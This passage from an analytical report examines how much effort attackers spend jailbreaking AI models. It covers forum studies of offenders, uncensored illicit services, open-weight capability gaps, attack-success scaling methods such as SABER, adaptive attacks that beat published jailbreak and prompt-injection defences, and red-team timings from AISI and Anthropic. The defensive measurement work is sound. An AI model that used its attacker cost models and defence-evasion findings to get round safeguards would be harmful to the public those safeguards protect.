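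Hughes and colleagues used a much larger collection from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads started on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and later extended the sample to 175,290 threads up to July 2026. They sorted the threads by topic with software and analysed 3,203 from the original sample by hand. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

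They found little sign that AI had brought unskilled people into technical cybercrime. Skilled offenders used coding assistants much as other programmers do, to check for errors or write routine code. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts, and many valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. AI had made more difference in businesses that were already automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams.

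This changes the estimate for the petty fraudster. In the earlier example, the outside option was an open-weight model that earned $300 of the extra $400 a month. If an old script earns $380 of it, the jailbreak adds only $20 a month, or $40 over two months, which pays for one hour of searching. The guess of 20 hours then looks far too high for offenders of this kind.

Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that safeguards limit new kinds of harm. They acknowledge that their method misses some AI discussions. Their software failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards known to be about AI, so its monthly counts are probably too low. The study also deliberately leaves out organised crime groups and states, the attackers with the largest budgets.

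### Illicit AI services

Some sellers offer criminals an AI model without safeguards, often under a name like WormGPT. If these products worked well, a buyer could skip the search for a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found frequent advertisements for them up to late 2024 and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether they were useful. They also summarise an earlier study of 160 forum threads, which found that few criminals had successfully adopted custom-made products. Most of the discussion was about jailbreaking or using mainstream models.

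Many of these services are wrappers, in which the seller puts a new name and web page on someone else's model. The "Malla" study examined 212 services using data from 2023 and found that they relied on only eight underlying models or services. More recently, Google investigated Xanthorox, whose seller advertised an independent model, and found that the service depended on jailbroken commercial models (Hultquist, 2026, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*).

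Others use open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 about uncensored models, which together named 61 such models. Twenty of the listings promoted finished applications, including a version of WormGPT whose seller claimed to use GPT-J-6B, a small open-weight model from 2021. In the other twelve, users explained how to run an uncensored model on one's own computer, which removes the need for a seller.

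These numbers can't be combined into a market share, because the 212 services and the 32 listings come from different years and the researchers counted different things. The examples do show that all the main types exist. The type matters to a developer because it can shut down a wrapper around its own model by fixing the jailbreak or banning the accounts, but it can do nothing about a service that runs on downloaded weights.

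The third kind of product is a stolen account. A criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other gangs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting, because some sellers cheat them. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole those customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

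*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Criminals may value the strongest models more than they used to, but prices would also rise if companies cancelled stolen accounts faster, or if more people in countries without official access wanted them for ordinary work. A stolen account also still has the model's safeguards, so its price measures the value of access rather than of a jailbreak.

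### How open-weight models limit what a jailbreak is worth

An attacker who runs an open-weight model doesn't risk a ban and may not meet any refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Jailbreaking a stronger, closed model therefore gives such an attacker only the capability that the open-weight model lacks.

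Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, but both found a gap of less than a year.

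One way to measure the hacking advantage of a six-month lead is to compare the length of the tasks each model can complete, in hours of human work. If that length doubles every D months and open-weight models are L months behind closed ones, the closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a lag of about 5.7 months, which gives a factor of about two. With the same doubling time, a four-month lag gives 1.6 and a ten-month lag gives 3.4.

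A model that can complete tasks twice as long won't necessarily double an offender's income. An open-weight model may already do everything a fraudster needs, so a jailbreak would add nothing. But a gang whose plan is just beyond the open-weight model's ability would gain the plan's full value.

The open-weight alternative is already good enough for some serious attacks. Epoch AI gave the model GLM 5.3 public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Suppose a jailbroken closed model could do the same for $200. An attacker who wanted all six would save $4,800, enough to justify 120 hours of searching at $40 an hour, however much the attacks brought in.

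The gap also limits how long a jailbreak stays valuable. Suppose the ransomware group from the earlier example finds one on the day a new model comes out, and the developer never fixes it. The jailbreak earns the group $50,000 a month more than the best open-weight model would, until an equally good open-weight model appears six and a half months later, so it is worth at most $325,000. With a four-month gap, the limit would be $200,000. If the gap is six and a half months but the group finds the jailbreak five months after release, it has only six weeks of advantage left, worth $75,000. In practice, the developer will probably block the jailbreak before the gap closes, so the limit will depend on how quickly it does that.

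The release of a better closed model raises this cap, and the release of a better open-weight model lowers it. An attacker whose old jailbreak still works on the new closed model gets the extra value with no more effort. Within months of setting a threshold, a developer may find that the safeguard is blocking abilities anyone can get by downloading a model, or that a new model has made jailbreaks far more valuable than they assumed.

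The behaviour of criminals suggests that restricting the best closed models is still useful, at least for now, although Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it no longer achieves much. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Few people would go to this trouble if a free model were just as good.

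The best alternative may also be another closed model. Zhipu and the biology platform both turned to a competitor, and offenders generally mix tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different points in an operation. If two equally capable models are on sale and one has weak safeguards, offenders gain almost nothing by jailbreaking the other, even if open-weight models are a year behind. A developer that relies on a competitor's weak safeguards to draw attacks away could face many more attacks as soon as the competitor strengthens them.

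### Do offenders avoid hard jailbreaks, or do the good ones go unseen?

The optimistic interpretation is that most offenders don't want to work hard on a jailbreak. They try a simple pretext and, if it fails, use a weaker model or an old script. This fits the work-averse attacker described earlier, the forum studies, and Zhipu's retreat from Fable. If it is right, a safeguard that takes a day or two to beat will deter most people who might misuse a model, and spending ten times as much on the safeguard will deter few more.

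The pessimistic interpretation is that companies mostly catch careless offenders. Suppose 1,000 offenders use simple pretexts and a company catches half of them, while 100 use sophisticated jailbreaks and it catches 5%. The company will see 500 simple cases and five sophisticated ones. Offenders who use sophisticated jailbreaks will make up about 1% of its records but 9% of all offenders, and each of them may do much more damage.

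Detection is probably uneven. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group apparently ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no AI company could read its prompts. The biology platform used a service that kept no record of its conversations. Forums are also an incomplete source, because people who have a valuable jailbreak have reason not to discuss it in public.

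Even a complete record of past offenders could lead a developer to underestimate how much effort attackers can make. Simple methods may be common only because they have worked, since even a patient attacker has no reason to spend a week on something better if a one-minute pretext is enough. When the developer strengthens its safeguards, some of the same people may be able to spend far more time and effort than they needed before.

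The optimistic interpretation seems right for petty offenders on present evidence. Forum researchers and AI companies look for them in quite different ways, and both find people who prefer easy methods. The evidence is much weaker for states and well-organised gangs. The forum study excludes them, they have the skill to hide, and the one systematic search in Anthropic's account involved more than 12,000 attempts.

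### Data that would settle the question

AI companies could publish how many attempts and hours each offender spent after a refusal before first succeeding or giving up. An evaluator estimating offenders' budgets should include both groups, and should treat the figures for those who succeeded as minimums, because they might have kept trying if they hadn't succeeded. Averaging only the successful searches would leave out everyone who gave up.

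The launch of a better-protected model is a natural experiment. A company could follow accounts it already suspects and record how many stop, move to a weaker model or keep trying. If nearly all of them leave within an hour, moderate safeguards are working. If many continue for weeks, their earlier reliance on simple pretexts was a poor guide to their patience. Accounts that leave the platform are harder to interpret, because the offender may have opened a new account or found another company's model.

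A company could estimate how many offenders it misses by comparing the attackers it bans with those investigators find by starting from victims. Suppose it bans 800 attackers in a year, and investigators separately identify 100 attackers who used its model. If the company had banned 20 of those 100, it is catching about 20% of attackers, which implies roughly 4,000 in total. The method assumes that both searches are equally likely to find any attacker. Skilled attackers can probably evade both, so the true total would be higher.

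To find offenders whom neither search catches, reviewers could examine a random sample of conversations that no classifier had flagged, with suitable privacy protections. But misuse is rare. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a serious attacker, a random sample of 100,000 accounts would include no serious attackers 37% of the time. A company would therefore have to oversample riskier groups, such as new accounts that make heavy use of hacking tools, and adjust the estimate to account for the oversampling.

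## Turn a fixed-budget test score into a curve of success against effort

A fixed-budget test gives only one point on the curve of success against effort. The full curve shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at each level of effort. Records of real attackers could show how much effort they are willing to make, so an evaluator could use the same curve to estimate the chance of success for both the fraudster and the ransomware group.

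### What jailbreak benchmarks fix

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test for comparing attacks and models. It can fix the harmful requests, the attack, the number of attempts and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success). Changing any of these can change the score.

Many current conventions come from two benchmarks published in 2024. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used 510 harmful requests to test 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Models gave one answer to each attack prompt, with their randomness switched off. The researchers also fixed answer length, because they found that length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% under the simple judges used in earlier papers.

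Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote or borrowed 100 requests for *JailbreakBench* and set up a public leaderboard. To choose a judge, they compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. A program that looked for stock phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 70B agreed 90.7% of the time. The leaderboard records the number of queries but doesn't limit it. For one defended model, the average ranged from 25 queries for one attack to 12.8 million for another.

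Researchers still used these lists in 2026, with very different budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) took requests from both benchmarks and allowed at most ten attempts per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* used 159 HarmBench requests and up to 1,000 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used 400 requests from AdvBench, an older list, with up to 10,000 attempts on each. Any of the resulting success rates, like Gray Swan's single-attempt rates, could appear in a headline as "the attack success rate".

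### Why scores at different budgets can't be compared

Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the new attack produced 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The established attack refined its prompt over 500 steps and then produced a single answer. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the extra tries could explain much of the gap.

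Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker would succeed just by repeating a request. They sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a higher randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised attacks that Chu and colleagues had tried on that model scored 88% with about 50 tries, according to a slightly different judge. Many of the 160 requests were mild, which probably raised both figures. Still, an evaluator who leaves out this baseline may credit a technique with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

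The ranking of two attacks can reverse as attackers make more attempts. In one comparison in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, an attack that makes random edits to the prompt did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write jailbreaks, but was ahead by the fifteenth. A developer that tests only first attempts would fix the wrong weakness first if its attackers keep trying.

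Judges make mistakes too. For a single attempt, the expected score is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly accepts × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One model scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two models. Wrong acceptances do much more damage as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, then after 100 attempts per request it will have reported at least one success for 63% of the requests that never succeeded. People should therefore check the reported successes, especially when a request has only one reported success among many failures.

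### What a test with no successes leaves open

What a test with no successes shows also depends on its budget. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero successes in 520 independent trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only true rates above 0.57%. Benchmark prompts often come in families with similar wording, which makes them less informative. If each family has ten members whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.1%.

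Suppose the true success rate is 0.57%, and an attacker makes 100 attempts on each request. If every request has the same 0.57% chance on each attempt, about 44% of requests will succeed at least once. But if 0.57% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, only 0.57% will have succeeded after 100 attempts. Trying each request once can't distinguish these cases. To draw a curve, testers need to try each request several times and record every outcome.

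### Measuring effort in computation

Some attempts take much more work than others, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measured effort in computation instead of counting attempts. They added up the arithmetic done by the target model, the judge and any model that helped write the prompts. For each budget from one to ten attempts, they plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computation spent per request. They call the result a risk-compute curve.

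One way to summarise such a curve is to report the computation used by the time half the requests have succeeded. The table gives this figure in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on HarmBench.

| Attack | Success within ten attempts | Computation to 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's internal weights | 73% | 399.7 TFLOPs |
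| A second model rewrites the prompt after each failure | 97% | 38.9 TFLOPs |
| Ready-made templates | 94% | 22.8 TFLOPs |

The attack that needs the most computation uses about 18 times as much as the one that needs the least, and it works less often. An attacker with a choice would use the templates, so the developer should judge the model by the templates' score of 22.8.

The measured improvement from one model to another also depends on the attack. Compared with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the 7B version took 20 times as much computation to break with the weight-guided search, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Even the 2.8-fold increase is partly due to the larger model using more computation for every answer, whether or not it resists better.

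For setting a threshold, the main weakness of these curves is that they count computation, which is cheap, but not the time spent choosing an attack and getting it to run, which could take hours. Ten attempts on each of 200 requests with the weight-guided search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. If the processor costs $2 an hour, three minutes costs ten cents, the value of nine seconds of the fraudster's time at $40 an hour.

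Ten attempts is also a short search, and attackers can't run the weight-guided method directly on a closed model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on a small open model and used them on a larger one, success levelled off at 15%.

### Putting human time back

An evaluator can convert attempts into money by adding the attacker's time:

cost of search = set-up hours × value of an hour + attempts × (price of an attempt + checking hours per attempt × value of an hour)

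Suppose the fraudster spends ten hours, worth $400, writing a script and then pays a cent per attempt. Ignoring the time spent checking answers, 100 attempts cost $401 and 10,000 cost $500. Making 10,000 attempts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 1,667 hours.

Checking answers can be a large part of an attacker's effort. At 30 seconds per answer, reading 10,000 answers would take 83 hours, but software can do much of this work. When Chouldechova and colleagues used an automatic scorer instead of the tester's judge to choose the best answer, the success rate fell only modestly. An attacker without access to the judge can therefore still find most of the useful answers.

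### How SABER extends the curve

Directly measuring the success rate at 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests would take 1.59 million attempts for every combination of attack and model. SABER, the method proposed in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimates the later part of the curve from a smaller test.

It starts by giving each request its own chance of success, p, which stays the same on every attempt. As before, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N.

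SABER assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When α is small, many requests have a chance very close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives, for large N:

share of requests still unanswered ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. The curve has this shape because, after N attempts, most of the requests still unanswered have a chance of success per attempt below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Making ten times as many attempts therefore multiplies the remaining failures by 10^(−α), which leaves half of them if α is 0.3 and 79% if α is 0.1.

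To estimate α, the tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The measured success rate at n then serves as an anchor. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n attempts removes C and leaves:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The researchers tried this with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and their predictions differed from the measured rates by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request will keep succeeding at the rate already observed, was off by 12.04 points. Its main fault is treating a request that has failed 100 times as one that will never succeed.

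In SABER's worst case, the true rate was 88.6% and the prediction was 82.5%. It underestimated the rate more often than it overestimated it, which is the dangerous error for a developer. The Beta distribution failed or only marginally passed a statistical check in three of the 12 combinations, although the predictions in those cases were still far better than the simpler method's.

Another difficulty is that under a Beta distribution, every request eventually succeeds. If a classifier always blocks some requests, the real curve will level off below 100%. The researchers describe a version of the formula that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but a tester can't establish that share from failures alone. A request that has failed 1,000 times may be unbreakable, or it may succeed once in a million attempts.

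Testers can get a better estimate of α by spreading their attempts across many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Many testers might instead make 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, which would have given a less precise estimate.

### An example with two values of alpha

Suppose 20% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. The table extends this result using two values of α and, for comparison, includes a safeguard where every request is equally likely to succeed.

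| Attempts per request | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | Same chance for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 60% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 80% | over 99.9% |

A report that gave only the first row would make all three safeguards look equally good. The researchers' fitted values ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so 0.3 is well within the range and 0.1 is slightly below it. These figures use the large-N formula. With the researchers' correction for smaller budgets, the 80% falls to about 76% and the 50% hardly changes.

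The formula can also be used to calculate how many attempts a given success rate requires. To reach 50% success, an attacker would need about 480 attempts per request if α is 0.3 and about 11,000 if it is 0.1. At ten minutes per attempt, that would take about two weeks of full-time work in the first case and most of a year in the second. With a script that costs a cent per attempt, it would cost about $5 and $110, respectively.

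Since α is an estimate, the prediction needs an interval. If the estimate is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, α could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.4. The predicted success rate is then 50–68% at 1,000 attempts and 68–87% at 10,000. These ranges are still too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the 20% figure, which is about six points either way with 159 requests.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

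The interval also assumes that the formula itself is right, and researchers disagree about this. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found two kinds of curve. When they repeated harmful requests without adding anything, failures shrank as a power of the number of attempts, as SABER predicts. When they added text optimised to defeat the model's training, failures on weaker models shrank much faster:

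share still unanswered ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν plays the same role as α. The extra factor, e^(−μN), appears when even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of success on every attempt. On a stronger model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, the power law still held with the added text.

A small exponential term can be hard to detect in a short test. Suppose again that 20% of requests succeed at 100 attempts. A curve with ν = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005 reaches about 60% at 1,000 attempts, the same as the plain power law with α = 0.3. At 10,000 attempts, the plain power law gives 80%, while the curve with the exponential term gives more than 99%.

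Biroli disputes both descriptions. In experiments on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, and showed no sign of settling. If this is typical, a fixed α estimated from early attempts will make a safeguard look stronger than it is at large budgets. SABER's tendency to underestimate is consistent with that.

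Biroli attributes the exponential curve to short lists of requests. Each request's chance of remaining unanswered falls exponentially with effort, and a benchmark score averages over all the requests. Once the easier requests have succeeded, the curve follows the single hardest one and looks exponential. When Biroli took random subsets of the requests, the curve became exponential later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

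Both explanations fit what Halder and colleagues saw. Optimised text could give every request a minimum chance of success, but it could also make all the requests easier, so that a short list runs out sooner. Biroli's theory covers random variations of a prompt and excludes the optimised attacks in the other study, so it can't show which explanation is right. Repeating the optimised attack on longer and longer lists would help distinguish them. If the exponential part keeps moving to larger budgets, the length of the list is probably responsible.

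The cause may not matter much to an attacker with ten particular questions. That list is also short, and once nine questions have answers, the remaining effort depends entirely on the tenth.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of formula. On the same answers, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other 0.3%. When people checked the flags without knowing which judge had raised them, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's and 79% of the second's. On one small Qwen model, the hardest request needed about 100 attempts according to the first judge and would need about 20,000 according to the second.

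### Forecasting the most effective prompt

SABER covers repeated attempts on a fixed list of requests. After release, thousands of people write their own prompts, and the developer may care more about the best prompt any of them finds. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how effective that prompt will be from a small sample that has not yet produced any unwanted outputs.

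They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the target model would produce a particular harmful answer. A developer can read such probabilities from its own model, so it can measure how close a failed prompt came to producing that answer.

The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. When −log(−log p) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts for these probabilities, the points lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

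When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. A tenfold error can still change a decision. If the forecast is that the best prompt will work 1% of the time, the true rate could be 0.1% or 10%. Someone repeating the prompt by hand would need about 167 hours on average to succeed at the lower rate, and less than two hours at the higher rate.

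Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and most of their results concern whether a model produces one exact harmful sentence. A smaller experiment that accepted any answer containing a key term also gave good forecasts. In both cases, the later prompts came from the same source as the sample. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would write different prompts, and the line might no longer give good forecasts.

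### How far to extrapolate and what to report

Reasonable evidence supports extending a curve tenfold for repeated attempts with the same attack. SABER's average error when doing this was less than two points, though on only two models, neither among the strongest available. A developer should test its own safeguard the same way by predicting the result at 1,000 attempts from the first 100, then making the remaining 900 on at least some of the requests.

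A hundredfold extension is much less certain. Biroli fitted several formulas to the first 100 attempts and compared their predictions with results up to 10,000 attempts. SABER's Beta distribution was off by a typical factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another when predicting the share of requests still unanswered. Biroli's own formula, which lets the exponent change, was off by a factor of about 1.2. The 80% success rate in the example leaves 20% of requests unanswered. If that 20% were too high by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, which is the direction of error a rising exponent implies, the true success rate would be 88–90%.

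None of these studies tried a hundredfold forecast on a leading commercial model protected by classifiers. For such a system, the forecast is better treated as one scenario among several. The developer could calculate forecasts using a power law, a curve with a small exponential term and a curve that levels off, then check whether its release decision would be the same under all three.

Reports should then give the whole curve, its interval and the largest budget tested. Readers also need to know what the testers counted. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the chance that a single answer would be harmful, which is the starting point for any curve.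 Across nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and total cases.

A usable report for the example with α = 0.3 might look like this. The costs are for one request, and the script costs another $400 to set up.

| Attempts | Success rate | 95% interval | Basis | Cost by script | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 15–27% | Measured on 159 requests | $1 | 17 hours |
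| 1,000 | 60% | At least 50–68% | Extended tenfold | $10 | 167 hours |
| 10,000 | 80% | At least 68–87% | Extended a hundredfold | $100 | 1,667 hours |

The evaluator can now estimate the evasion cost of a whole project. Suppose a fraud scheme needs answers to 20 harmful requests, and the fraudster has to search separately for each. Allowing up to 1,000 attempts per request would cost at most $600, including the script, and produce about 12 answers. Allowing 10,000 would cost up to $2,400 and produce about 16. The fraudster's $800 budget covers the 1,000-attempt limit, so the safeguard holds only if 12 answers are too few to run the scheme.

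## Measure the effort of attackers who learn

The effort curves described so far come mostly from attacks that run the same way however often they fail. A person or an AI agent can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something different. Repeated random attempts therefore understate what these attackers can do, and the error grows as the search gets longer.

### How learning changes the curve

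Suppose a safeguard lets through one random attempt in a thousand. One attacker keeps making random attempts. Another starts with the same chance of success but learns from each refusal, so each attempt is 5% more likely to work than the last.

| Attempts | Chance of success without learning | Chance of success with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 93% |

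The 5% is invented, and real attackers don't improve this steadily. But a tester who stops at ten attempts would hardly notice the difference between these attackers, and by the hundredth attempt the one who improves has almost certainly succeeded. Extending the curve with SABER wouldn't reveal this difference, because SABER assumes that a request has the same chance of success on every attempt.

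Learning also affects when people give up. The fraudster in the earlier example stopped after 14 hours because each failure made the safeguard look stronger. If the fraudster also learned something in those hours, a fifteenth might be worth spending.

What an attacker learns from one request can help with the next. A scheme that needs 20 harmful answers might take one long search and 19 short ones, so a test that starts the search over for every request will overestimate the total effort.

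### Twelve defences against adapted attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to the defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

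One defence, which marks the text a model should trust, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Another, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. A detector called PIGuard did better than most, but the adapted attack succeeded 71% of the time.

Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The others deal with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. The adapted attacks beat the two jailbreak defences on 98% and 100% of requests, so the result holds for jailbreaks too, but the sample is small. The 12 included Google's Model Armor but not the classifiers that protect Claude or ChatGPT.

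Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence would fail, not how much work that would take. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. A developer setting a threshold also needs to know what that day costs. Eight processors at $2 an hour each would cost $384 for 24 hours, which is within the fraudster's $800 budget, although someone would first have to build the search.

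### People compared with automated search

The same researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks trusted text. On a selected set of tasks and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

The participants' result was collective, so most of them may have been much worse than the software. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of solving a task, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one solved it. The crowd's result is a better guide to what a popular model will face, but what one fraudster can do is better estimated from an individual's success rate.

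When the software attacked detectors, it had the advantage of seeing how confident the detector was, which a developer can hide from its customers. But people succeeded even with limited information about the system. A developer that tests only with software will probably miss some jailbreaks that people can find.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. Davies gave several of these figures in December 2025 and called time a rough metric.

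| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, tested on different harms | 10 minutes for harms other than biological misuse | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the change between the two systems in the top row as a 40-fold increase in expert effort. But the experts spent ten minutes using a publicly known weakness to beat the older system and seven hours developing a new jailbreak for the newer one, so the two times measure different kinds of work.

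One search is also weak evidence about the average search time. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one seven-hour search would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of about 2 to 276 hours. Repeating the search with several independent teams would narrow this range considerably.

The differences between types of harm largely reflect where companies have invested in protection. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will resist jailbreaks for as long as the current one, or that a five-hour result for biology is a good guide to fraud.

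AISI's 2026 results suggest that some companies have extended strong protection to hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time. That is far longer than the ten minutes in the table for harms outside biology, though the models and requests differed.

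Later that year, AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. Penligent, a security company, says OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the model) describes universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some of which took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

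By contrast, FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000. AISI's staff below senior level earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly $98 an hour, so a six-hour search costs less than $600 in wages.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI's experts had worked on jailbreaks for years and FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the problems AISI found. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* includes GPT-5.6 Sol among the models for which researchers have found universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 was an estimate for random search, and a skilled attacker who learns may pay much less.

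### What developers' own tests add

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These percentages don't measure how much longer an attacker who learns would have to search. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar jailbreaks, an attacker might need only a modest change to get through.

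OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and runs new automated attacks, according to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Repeating old jailbreaks shows whether attackers can still succeed by copying them. If OpenAI adapts the new attacks to the current safeguards, they better show how well the model would withstand attackers who learn.

Robustness can also get worse between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had to adjust when these newer models refuse high-risk requests, because it had seen their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Any estimate of search hours based on GPT-6 would have been out of date within months.

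A test of the complete system can hide a weak layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that every version with full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biological screening. But when OpenAI turned off the classifiers on an early version, the model itself rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even without classifiers. Before that update, the model would rarely have refused an attacker who had learned to get past the classifiers.

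### Anthropic's trials with outside testers

Anthropic has run several trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains using written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In the original trial, it offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

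The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and let the public attack the new version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a successor that uses less compute. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers had found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

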